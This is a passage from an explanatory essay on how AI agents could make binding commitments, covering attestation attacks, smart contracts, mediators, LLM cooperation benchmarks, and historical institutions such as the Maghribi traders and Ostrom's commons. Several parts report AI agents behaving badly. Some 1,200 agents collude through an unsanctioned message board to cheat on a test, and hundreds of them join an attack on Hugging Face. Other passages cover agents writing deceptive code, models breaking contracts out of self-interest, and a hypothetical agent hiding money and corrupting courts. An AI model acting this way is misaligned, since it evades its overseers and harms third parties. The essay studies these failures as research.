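
The danger became practical in 2025, when researchers disclosed two attacks called TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that an attacker places a small device between a computer's memory and the slot that holds it. Both attacks exploit the fact that current chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same text, which helps an attacker extract secrets. On some Intel systems, these secrets include the key that signs the attestation, so the attacker can forge evidence. Sakurai considers it unrealistic,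 as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Sakurai proposes verifying who guards the machine. An organization such as a cloud provider would issue a certificate for each chip it guards. The verifier would check that the chip named in the certificate matches the chip that produced the attestation. In tests, each step took less than 10 milliseconds. The certificate shows that a machine belongs to the organization, but doesn't protect the machine from tampering by insiders.

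This may be enough for ordinary businesses, because they already trust large cloud providers. But two AIs that run their own data centres would have to move the relevant programs onto machines that someone else guards, so Sakurai's solution makes an outside party more important.

### Commitments on a blockchain

Cryptography can fix an agent's choice without revealing it. The agent combines its choice with a secret random number and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the result. Later it reveals the choice and the number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. This proves that the agent didn't change its announced choice after learning its rival's, which is useful in auctions, but it doesn't force the agent to act on that choice.

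An agent can also prove that it ran a computation correctly without disclosing the data. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such proofs could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made the networks 10 to 20 times slower. Jin and colleagues still describe this kind of proof as prohibitively expensive.

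A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. It can carry out a promise as well as record it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example in which one agent writes a contract that will pay another under certain conditions, and the second agent verifies it by reading it on the blockchain. The contract cannot be bribed, unlike the third person in Schelling's story of the house buyer, who would call off the bet for a modest sum.

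Smart contracts work best when everything that matters happens on the blockchain. If a contract depends on whether an agent destroyed a weapon, someone has to report it, and the contract will act on a false report just as it would on a true one. Sun and colleagues also describe how the people who assemble transactions into the shared record can exploit their position by simulating the effects of a pending trade and inserting their own trade just before or after it.

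Most such systems rely on catching and punishing cheats. Suppose an agent loses a deposit of 30 if others catch it breaking the deal. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 15, enough to deter cheating that would gain 10. But if cheating would gain 1,000 on one occasion in a hundred, the deposit fails to deter it when the most is at stake. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from this sort of imbalance.

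A contract may also cover only part of what people care about. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that if developers commit an agent by modifying its weights, its user can still shut it down. Mistakes are much harder to repair when nobody can cancel a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments could leave people without recourse in an emergency and help agents extort each other.

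### Who would watch the mediator?

Rivals who don't want to show each other their programs could send them to a mediator, which would run both in a closed environment, work out an agreement and announce only the result. It could also hold deposits or guard the machines that run the programs. But the parties would have to trust that the mediator had examined the right programs and reported honestly.

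Sun and colleagues point out that a mediator can take bribes to misreport what it saw, and that no single participant may be able to prove it. A mediator can also favour one of several possible agreements without lying outright. In one line of experiments they cite, agents learned to offer contracts that kept almost all the gains from cooperation for themselves.

Leskelä considers an arbitrator AI far more capable than the parties, whose only aim is to verify commitments. The parties could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it, or human developers might create one in advance. It would have to keep improving as the parties did, and they would have to pay for it, so it would be worthwhile only if better commitments saved them more than it cost. They might need it only temporarily, though, if the early agreements locked in a fairly cooperative order.

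A network of trust could require fewer resources. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a history together. A and C can then verify an agreement through B. The method extends trust that already exists, but B may have its own reasons to deceive them.

### Agents that would break the law

Some agreements have to be made before the agents that could undermine them exist. For example, two companies racing to build AGI might agree to adopt the same safety measures and share the eventual profits, so that neither needs to cut corners to win. Either company could be sued if it broke the contract.

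Suppose one company later tells a very capable agent to maximize the value of the company's shares. The agent could create another agent that secretly earns money and sends it to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so the other side would have little to recover even if it won in court. The agent might also corrupt the court. A company that foresees this has less reason to sign the agreement.

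Under one proposed remedy, both companies would promise that all their advanced agents will follow the law and treat the agreement as binding on themselves. A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, would check the agents and how their developers trained them. Neither company could use AI to gain an advantage in a lawsuit unless the other had equal access to it. This would close some loopholes, but the inspector would face the same problem as in Nisan's example, because a company could show it a law-abiding agent and run a different one.

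### Fighting before agents can make themselves readable

Agents might eventually solve these problems, but they may be able to fight long before they do. In the sequence Leskelä describes, powerful early systems are poor at committing and their successors are better, which would leave a dangerous period before the successors arrive. The rapid shifts in power that Goldstein describes could make that period worse, because a side that expects to fall behind has a strong reason not to wait for better ways of verifying promises.

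Even if AIs come to coordinate as easily as *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts, they may develop that ability gradually. Some AIs will probably coordinate better than others, and people may hand over much of their control while AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans. In that case, people would not face a perfectly united group of AIs while people were still in charge. They could watch groups of coordinating AIs grow and respond before the danger became extreme.

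Gradual progress does not prevent AIs from acting as one agent later. It could also prolong the period in which commitments are strong enough to support some threats but too weak to settle disputes reliably. The extra time would be valuable only if people or AIs used it to build trusted hardware, train inspectors and set up courts.

### When less proof is enough

Optimists' partial answer to the true-copy problem is that AIs can merge by building a successor together, which doesn't require proof about each other's original programs. But each must still understand the successor well enough to predict its behavior. If it is a trained network, both have to check its training data and procedure, and the more capable party might hide a flaw that the other can't find. Joint building makes verification easier mainly because the parties can choose a design that both understand.

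Partial checks may be enough for smaller deals. Suppose an agent that cheats loses 10 if others detect it. If cheating gains it 2, any chance of detection above 20 percent makes cheating unprofitable. If cheating gains it 9, the chance has to be above 90 percent, and if it gains more than 10, even certain detection isn't enough. Agents could therefore break a large agreement into many small steps, as in the gradual transfer of resources during a merger.

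This works for goods and money, but it works less well when one breach would let an agent destroy those who could punish it, because they may then have no later step at which to respond.

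## What today's AI agents do when they can make binding agreements

Researchers have begun to give language-model agents contracts, mediators and readable programs to see whether the agents use them to cooperate. In most of these experiments, the researchers' software carries out the agreement, so an agent that has promised a payment can't withhold it, and the program an agent displays is the one that runs. These experiments therefore test whether agents make good use of binding agreements, but not whether agents could verify and enforce agreements themselves.

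### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They told every agent to maximize its own points and matched the models in every combination. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

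- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section.
- In a public goods game, each of three players could pay in one unit, which returned half a unit to every player.
- In a trust game, one player could invest with another, who would gain most by keeping the proceeds.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a price, and each could gain by slightly undercutting the other.

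The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 percent means that everyone defected and 100 percent that everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps.

| What the agents had | Share of the gain, all models equally common | Share of the gain after selection |
|---|---|---|
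| Nothing beyond the game itself | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation: new partners each round, whose recent actions they could see | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of partners' earlier partners as well | 23% | not calculated |
| Repetition: the same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

A contract here is a set of payments between the players that depend on what they do. Each agent drafts one, then votes for every draft it approves of. The draft with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random, and the players decide before playing whether to accept it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract could make a player who defects alone pay the other player 2. Defecting alone would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, and cooperating alone would earn 0 + 2 = 2. Since each player would still earn 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected,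 a player would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other did.

The agents propose and vote on mediators in the same way. A mediator is a published rule that chooses actions for every player who delegates to it. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating would then earn a player 2 if the other player also delegated, and would protect against exploitation otherwise. This resembles program equilibrium, except that the players share one program and don't have to read each other's.

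In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94 percent did. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only 50 to 67 percent of the time. A group needs only one good contract, though, and in most settings at least one proposed contract won every participant's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

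Contracts benefited some models more than others. The version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114 percent of what full cooperation would have given it, which was possible because contracts move points between players. Claude earned 56 percent and GPT-4o 45 percent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice to models that occasionally defect.

### Why reputation and repetition worked less well

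In theory, repetition should have been enough to sustain cooperation. Each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperate until someone defects can each expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player who defects from the start against such a player can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements, including the fuller form of reputation, can support cooperation between self-interested players, although universal defection is also an equilibrium.

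The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the agents used each arrangement. With changing partners, agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. They also did worse when they could see more of the history. A contract is easier to use because, once it is in force, agents can find the best action with very little reasoning. Weaker models had more trouble with mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed one, which is why contracts did better than mediators before selection but not after it.

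The uncertainty ranges for repetition and mediation overlap, so their ranking could change in another test. The results after selection come from a competition among six general-purpose models, none trained to exploit the others' contracts. The agents mostly explained their cooperation by their own gain, so there is little reason to expect them to keep cooperating after the contract ends. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, likewise found agents that cooperated while reasoning opportunistically.

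### Contracts in words and contracts in code

The payments in CoopEval all depend on a few possible actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a longer task in which one player often has to help before getting anything back. In its test, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Players score only if they reach the far corner, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip. They can promise to supply the chips for each other's later steps, but they can refuse when the time comes.

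The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models. Each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the others played each board once. Neither player could finish alone on 20 of the boards, only one could on 40, and both could on the other 20.

Without a contract, players failed to keep 32 percent of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller Qwen model. Some of these players had run out of chips, so the figures overstate deliberate cheating. But Fearon's commitment problem also arose. A player who alone controlled the squares next to the goal could secure a path first and then no longer needed the other player. Players in this position broke about 30 percent of their promises.

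Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate language model turned the conversation into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Once both players accepted the list, software transferred the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

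On the boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract and in 79 percent with a contract written in code. With a contract in ordinary language, both finished in 46 percent of games, a worse result than with no contract.

Poor enforcement doesn't seem to explain the drop, since only 3 of the 1,155 moves the separate model approved were mistakes. The players also negotiated about the same amount of help with both kinds of contract, which covered about 2.6 squares per game. They needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to make further deals during play. They agreed on 1.4 such deals per game with coded contracts, but only 0.7 with ordinary-language contracts. When they turned down a deal, they often reasoned that the contract already gave them what they needed.

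Contracts helped much less when players could swap chips on the spot. Across all boards, the share of games in which both players finished rose with a coded contract from 60 to 79 percent when players had to rely on promises, but only from 65 to 71 percent when they could swap immediately. We would expect this if the contracts work mainly by removing the risk of helping first.

Outside such a small game, a coded contract may not cover everything that happens. Ordinary language can deal with unforeseen events more easily, provided that agents write sensible terms and keep to them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current agents do neither reliably. They left out contingencies that language would have let them cover, got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did, and broke their contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding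 breaches in the prompt and having agents deal with each other repeatedly both reduced breaches, but often lowered value substantially. The paper concludes that real institutional incentives will be necessary. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

### Who gains when one side is stronger

On the 40 boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's average score was 68 percent higher with a coded contract than without a contract. The stronger player's score didn't change significantly.

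The stronger player could have refused to help unless it was well paid, but in 49 percent of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to work out a favourable deal while also working out the new path it would open up, so they settled for balanced terms. If so, the weaker player benefited from the other's poor bargaining, and more capable models might demand more.

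A third kind of contract, which let players promise each other points for reaching the goal, shows how this could happen. Points are easier to compare than squares and paths. In 39 percent of the unequal games with this contract, only one player was promised anything. GPT-4.1 also bargained harder when the players could see each other's positions and chips. The stronger player then secured a net promise of 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't, because it could see how much the weaker one needed the deal.

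### Writing programs that other agents can read

In the experiments so far, agents agreed on shared terms. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models instead wrote programs that receive each other's code before acting.

The researchers first checked whether models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It was still right 84 percent of the time after they replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes with programs that act partly at random.

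This question is easier than the one an agent faces in a real program game. A program that cooperates with a harmless partner may exploit a different one, and it may behave differently after reading the other program's code.

In the main experiment, agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains one point while the other loses two. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximize their score. Each pairing ran ten times, with ten stages per run. Before each new stage, each agent could study the other's last program and rewrite its own.

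The deceptive and purely self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead the other side, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly responded with defensive code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested type took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents. Readable code therefore did not generally protect cooperative agents.

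The agents also used their opponents' code less than the theory of program equilibrium would suggest. Their programs analysed it most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that reacted to the other side's past moves, which players can do without seeing any code. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition. The programs bound the agents for only one stage at a time and, unlike FairBot, none of the agents tried to prove anything about the other's program.

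People have had similar trouble. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other, where analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The paper instead has players write their strategies in prose, which a language model interprets. This could make conditional promises easier to write, but the players have to trust the model's interpretation.

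### Bank runs among newer models

By the autumn of 2026, more capable models were available than those tested in CoopEval, CT-Bench and the program games. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven newer models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

In one simulation, 15 copies of a model each have money in the same bank. A depositor who stays to the end gets 1.114 for each unit deposited if the bank survives, while one who withdraws gets 1. If too many withdraw, the bank has to sell its assets cheaply and fails. This resembles the stag hunt, because nobody gains by leaving if the others stay. In a second simulation, eight lenders decide whether to extend their loans or demand repayment when the loans fall due.

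The researchers compared ordinary play with three kinds of binding commitment. In the first, the bank or borrower could pay participants to stay. In the second, it could ask them to commit without payment. In the third, participants could form their own coalition. The last two let participants leave after giving notice. The table shows how often the bank or borrower survived, out of 35 runs in each case.

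| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Loans falling due | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |

Paying for commitments worked less well because the promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed, so there were few offers and fewer participants committed early. Early commitment seems to have mattered. Runs succeeded 82 percent of the time when participants committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds, compared with 37 percent when they committed 10 percent or less.

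Not all newer models benefited from coalitions. With Claude Sonnet 5, the bank survived all five runs with coalitions and none without them. With coalitions, it survived one run in five with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.6 Terra. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but the results don't suggest that greater general ability makes an agent better at using commitments.

The bank-run results may also exaggerate how badly agents coordinate without commitments. Depositors couldn't communicate in ordinary play, but the commitments also gave them information about what others intended. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of the commitments being binding. Depositors also reported a probability of withdrawing each round, which the software used to decide at random whether they withdrew. A depositor who answered "5 percent" in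 all twelve rounds would have a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at some point. On the published figures, the bank becomes insolvent once a little over half the money has been withdrawn, so even mild caution could bring it close to failure.

### Coordination without contracts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had given them a way to do so. Each was in its own closed environment, but they shared an unsanctioned message board and pooled their work over several days to get credit on the test by cheating. Greenblatt (2026) describes this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of an inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language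 page on the inquiry, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

The agents had no contract, deposit or court, and apparently didn't need one to cooperate. They came from one developer and were working on similar tasks, so an agent probably lost little by sharing a useful finding. That makes their situation closer to a stag hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nothing bound them to the group either. Hundreds of agents on the board didn't join the attack, and at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

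The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether agents with opposing aims could trust each other. It does show that agents can find ways to communicate that their developers didn't intend, which matters for any experiment or market that relies on agents using only the channels provided. The inquiry was also short, with its three investigators spending a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrating on a single week.

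The agents' success at working together was the problem for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Tewolde and colleagues warn that contracts and mediators could create the same problem, because agents may use them to collude at everyone else's expense.

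## Human commitments that held: traders, governments and shared resources

In most of the experiments above, software carried out whatever the agents agreed. People have usually had to arrange enforcement themselves, often against partners with good reason to cheat. Some of their arrangements lasted decades or even centuries. For the best-studied ones, we know who kept watch, what a cheat stood to lose and where the arrangement stopped working.

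### Merchants who shunned cheats

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could sell goods in Palermo without making the voyage by sending them to another trader, who would sell them as his agent. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The Maghribis, Jewish traders from North Africa west of Egypt and from Muslim Sicily and Spain, took this risk all over the Mediterranean. Nearly everything we know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

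*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) defends a theory Greif first published in 1989. He argues that the Maghribis kept their agents honest by acting as a group to punish cheating. An agent who cheated one member could expect no work from the others.

Greif explains that a merchant would turn away a capable agent who had cheated somebody else because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent can steal a shipment worth 20 but will then lose his future work. An agent in good standing expects ten more voyages for various merchants, so he earns more by staying honest if the fee is above 2 per voyage. A known cheat expects only the four voyages that one merchant will give him, because nobody else will hire him, so he needs more than 5 per voyage. Each merchant therefore saves money by joining the boycott if he expects the others to join it too, but has no reason to join if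 he expects them to hire the cheat.

Traders could also punish a suspected cheat by withholding money they owed him. Greif finds that 71 percent of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the records worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa, so most Maghribi agents had their own capital at risk. Around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā, an agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā complained that people had turned hostile and that his debtors were conspiring not to pay him.

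Agents made some effort to avoid suspicion. A trader in Palermo called Khallūf sold another man's pepper at a low price and then got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although the law didn't require it and he planned to do less business with the other man.

### Did courts do the work?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. They point out that the Maghribis registered partnerships in Jewish courts, used Muslim courts as well, and sometimes got the authorities to send soldiers after a debtor. The Maghribis also did business with Muslims, and a boycott among Maghribis could not have kept those Muslims honest.

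Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled well enough for collective punishment to work. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Accusations could be false too, especially if a trader could demand compensation from the person he accused, and the letters contain many angry denials.

Greif replies that he never claimed the Maghribis did without courts, and that the question is whether courts could stop a distant agent from cheating. In the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite, he finds at most four agency disputes among Maghribis that reached a Jewish court and none that reached a Muslim one. He also finds only six to ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents. On slow news, he argues that a merchant only had to find out about an agent before hiring him, not hear of every offence.

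The two sides have moved closer. According to Greif's summary, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the main means of enforcement in 2008, but by 2012 they held that the evidence was too thin to say how important it was. In the version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* published that year, they accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but still deny that this web was an exclusive coalition.

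Counting lawsuits can't show whether courts or reputation kept agents honest, because a court that deters cheating will also hear few cases, as Greif acknowledges. The experience of people who did sue is better evidence for his view that reputation mattered more. In 1085 a trader took legal action against a partner who had been avoiding him for about ten years, but only after hearing that the man was in Fustat. Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. Reputation was probably the main reason distant agents stayed honest. But courts helped reputations form by recording agreements and making accusations public, so the Maghribis don't show that traders can manage without any legal order.

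Their system had limits that Greif's theory predicts. Outsiders expected little future work from the group, so they had less to lose by cheating and cost more to hire as agents. Members seem to have cheated when the possible gain was unusually large or they had other plans. One defendant had made a big profit trading with Byzantine merchants. Another had arrived in Fustat with a very large sum and become an alchemist's pupil. Both cases fit Leskelä's argument that reputation helps less as the stakes rise.

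Traders could also continue to be punished after clearing their names. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained after being accused of embezzlement that his correspondents were ashamed to receive his letters. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concludes that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping associates or gaining new ones.

### A judge who keeps a list of debtors

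For much of the thirteenth century, the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, were the centre of international trade in Europe. Merchants came from too many places to know everyone else's trading record. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proposed that private judges had solved this problem by keeping the records centrally.

In their model, traders meet a new partner each time and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before trading, each can pay the judge to say whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. A trader who has paid for this check can also bring a complaint if the partner cheats. The judge then awards damages but can't collect them. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge can only add his name to the list of traders with unpaid judgments.

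With the payoffs from the first section, a trader gets 3 by cheating an honest partner and 2 by dealing honestly. Suppose the check costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5 and damages are 2. A trader who cheats and then pays damages ends up with 3 − 0.1 − 2 = 0.9, while an honest trader ends up with 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The victim complains because he receives 2 in damages for a fee of 0.5.

A cheat who refuses to pay saves 2 today. But at later fairs his partners will check his record and refuse to deal with him honestly, so he will get at most 1 each time instead of 1.9. If he expects to attend three more fairs, he loses 2.7 by refusing, so he does better to pay. Traders pay for this check because anyone who skips it loses the right to complain, which gives his partner a reason to cheat him.

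The arrangement is easy to run because nobody has to track any trader's whole history. According to Milgrom and colleagues, the judges gave merchants reasons to behave honestly, stay informed, give evidence, punish offenders and pay what they owed, even though each of these was a burden to the person doing it. The arrangement fails when a trader is on his last visit or can return under another name. The judge must also be honest, which requires that his future fees be worth more than any bribe to falsify the list.

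The account does not match the historical evidence well. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and one of the public institutions was a court dedicated to the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie also attribute the success and decline of the fairs to the policies of the public authorities. The counts of Champagne had protected foreign merchants and their property. After the county passed to the French crown in 1285, the kings taxed some of these merchants and excluded others to pressure rival rulers, and trade moved elsewhere.

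The legal historian Emily Kadens goes further in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, where she calls the story of a separate body of merchant law a myth and argues that traders had little need for one. The model still shows that a record of unpaid debts can be enough to make people pay, but the Champagne fairs can't be used as an example. What happened there suggests that traders relied on a ruler who found it worthwhile to treat them fairly.

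### A king who could not easily default

A ruler who enforces other people's contracts has trouble committing himself to repay a loan, because nobody can force him to. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt, owed mostly to London's goldsmith bankers. Lenders who feared such suspensions lent little and charged high interest.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave the Crown a way to bind itself. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took control of taxation, and the new monarchs could no longer suspend laws on their own authority. The Crown later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament authorized loans and set aside particular taxes to pay the interest. Many of its members, or their friends, had lent money to the government, so the people overseeing the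 debt would suffer from a default. A king who broke the bargain would have had trouble raising taxes for his next war. He also had reason to fear for his throne, since Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years.

North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the government could borrow. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest rate it paid fell from 14 percent on long-term loans in 1693 to 8 percent on the loan that founded the Bank of England in 1694, and to 3 percent by the 1730s.

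The timing of the fall in interest rates fits this explanation poorly, since the 14 percent loan came five years after the revolution. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) finds that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved with wars and political unrest. *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (Clark, 1996) finds no break around 1688 in the returns on land and other private investments. Those returns should have fallen if property in general had suddenly become safer.

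Clark's finding is less damaging to the narrower claim about public debt, because a king might threaten his bankers without threatening landowners. Stasavage (2003), in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State*, argues instead that the government's promise to repay was credible when the Whigs, the party with most of its creditors, were in power, and less credible when the Tories were. On this view, Parliament's constitutional power to veto a default does little to protect lenders if Parliament itself wants to default.

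The growth of the debt is hard to explain unless lenders had become more confident of repayment. But England also became much better at collecting taxes in these years, so lenders had reason to trust the government's ability to repay as well as its commitment to do so. The constitutional change probably mattered, though it didn't bring cheap credit immediately or by itself. It also shifted the commitment problem from the king to Parliament, which now bound the king but was itself bound only by its members' interests.

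### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

Each user of a shared resource gains by taking more than their share, while everyone bears the loss. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users had managed the resource themselves, sometimes for centuries. Many economists used to think that only private ownership or government control could prevent overuse.

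In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. Neighbours can easily check compliance by counting the cows, and the official who enforces the rule keeps half of every fine. Several Japanese villages sent detectives to patrol their shared forests and meadows, and an offender might have to hand over cash and sake on the spot.

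The fishers of Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, were fighting over the best places to set nets. From the 1970s they listed the usable spots each September and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day, so all of them got a turn at the good spots. The arrangement needed no inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to find an intruder, and the others would back him to protect their own turns.

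Irrigation around Valencia in Spain worked in a similar way. The farmer next in line for water waited nearby and could see whether the one before him took too much. Guards patrolled the canals, and a court of farmers met every Thursday outside the cathedral. Fines were usually small compared with what a farmer could gain by stealing water in a drought, but a farmer who was caught also lost standing with his neighbours, who all knew what he had done.

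Ostrom found eight conditions that were common in the lasting arrangements and mostly missing from those that failed:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
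- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments accept the users' right to make rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones with their own rules.

In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns at the good spots, but nobody enforced a limit on the number of nets. When fish prices rose, people kept adding nets until each earned very little. Outsiders could also cause trouble. On parts of Canada's Atlantic coast, officials drew up national regulations that took no account of the rules local fishers had made for themselves.

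Ostrom mostly studied small groups whose members expected their children to go on using the same resource, so her conditions may not be enough for larger or more mobile groups. The conditions have held up fairly well in similar settings. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for them. However, those studies mostly show that the conditions and success occur together, so it is unclear how much each condition contributes.

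### Talk, fines and both together

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested part of this in the laboratory. Their paper's title, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

Eight participants each received 25 tokens per round. A token in a safe investment paid 5 cents. If the group put *X* tokens into a shared resource, the resource paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, divided in proportion to what each participant had put in. The group's gain over the safe investment was therefore 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which peaks at 324 cents when the group invests 36 tokens. But if each participant does what is best for themselves, each will invest 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the gain falls to 128 cents, about 40 percent of the maximum.

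The experimenters varied whether participants could talk between rounds and whether they could pay a fee to fine someone. Any agreement they reached by talking was not binding, because everyone still decided in private.

| What participants could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Invest only | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
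| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines imposed on them | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone worked far better than it would have if the players had been purely self-interested. Fines alone were nearly useless. Participants who could fine each other but not talk had no agreed standard to enforce, and they imposed heavy fines, some of which looked like revenge. Groups that discussed a plan and then chose their own fines rarely needed them, and broke their agreements in only 4 percent of decisions. Groups that talked but decided against fines broke their agreements in 42 percent of decisions and got 56 percent of the possible gain.

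The last comparison probably makes fines look better than they are, because the groups that chose them may have been more cooperative to begin with. There were also few groups of each kind. But groups that had fines imposed on them after talking also did well, so the first groups' choice of fines can't explain the whole difference. The results don't fully support either Hobbes or the opposite view. Talk helped even without fines, but in this game fines helped most when people had first agreed what they were for.

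### Why countries gave up CFCs

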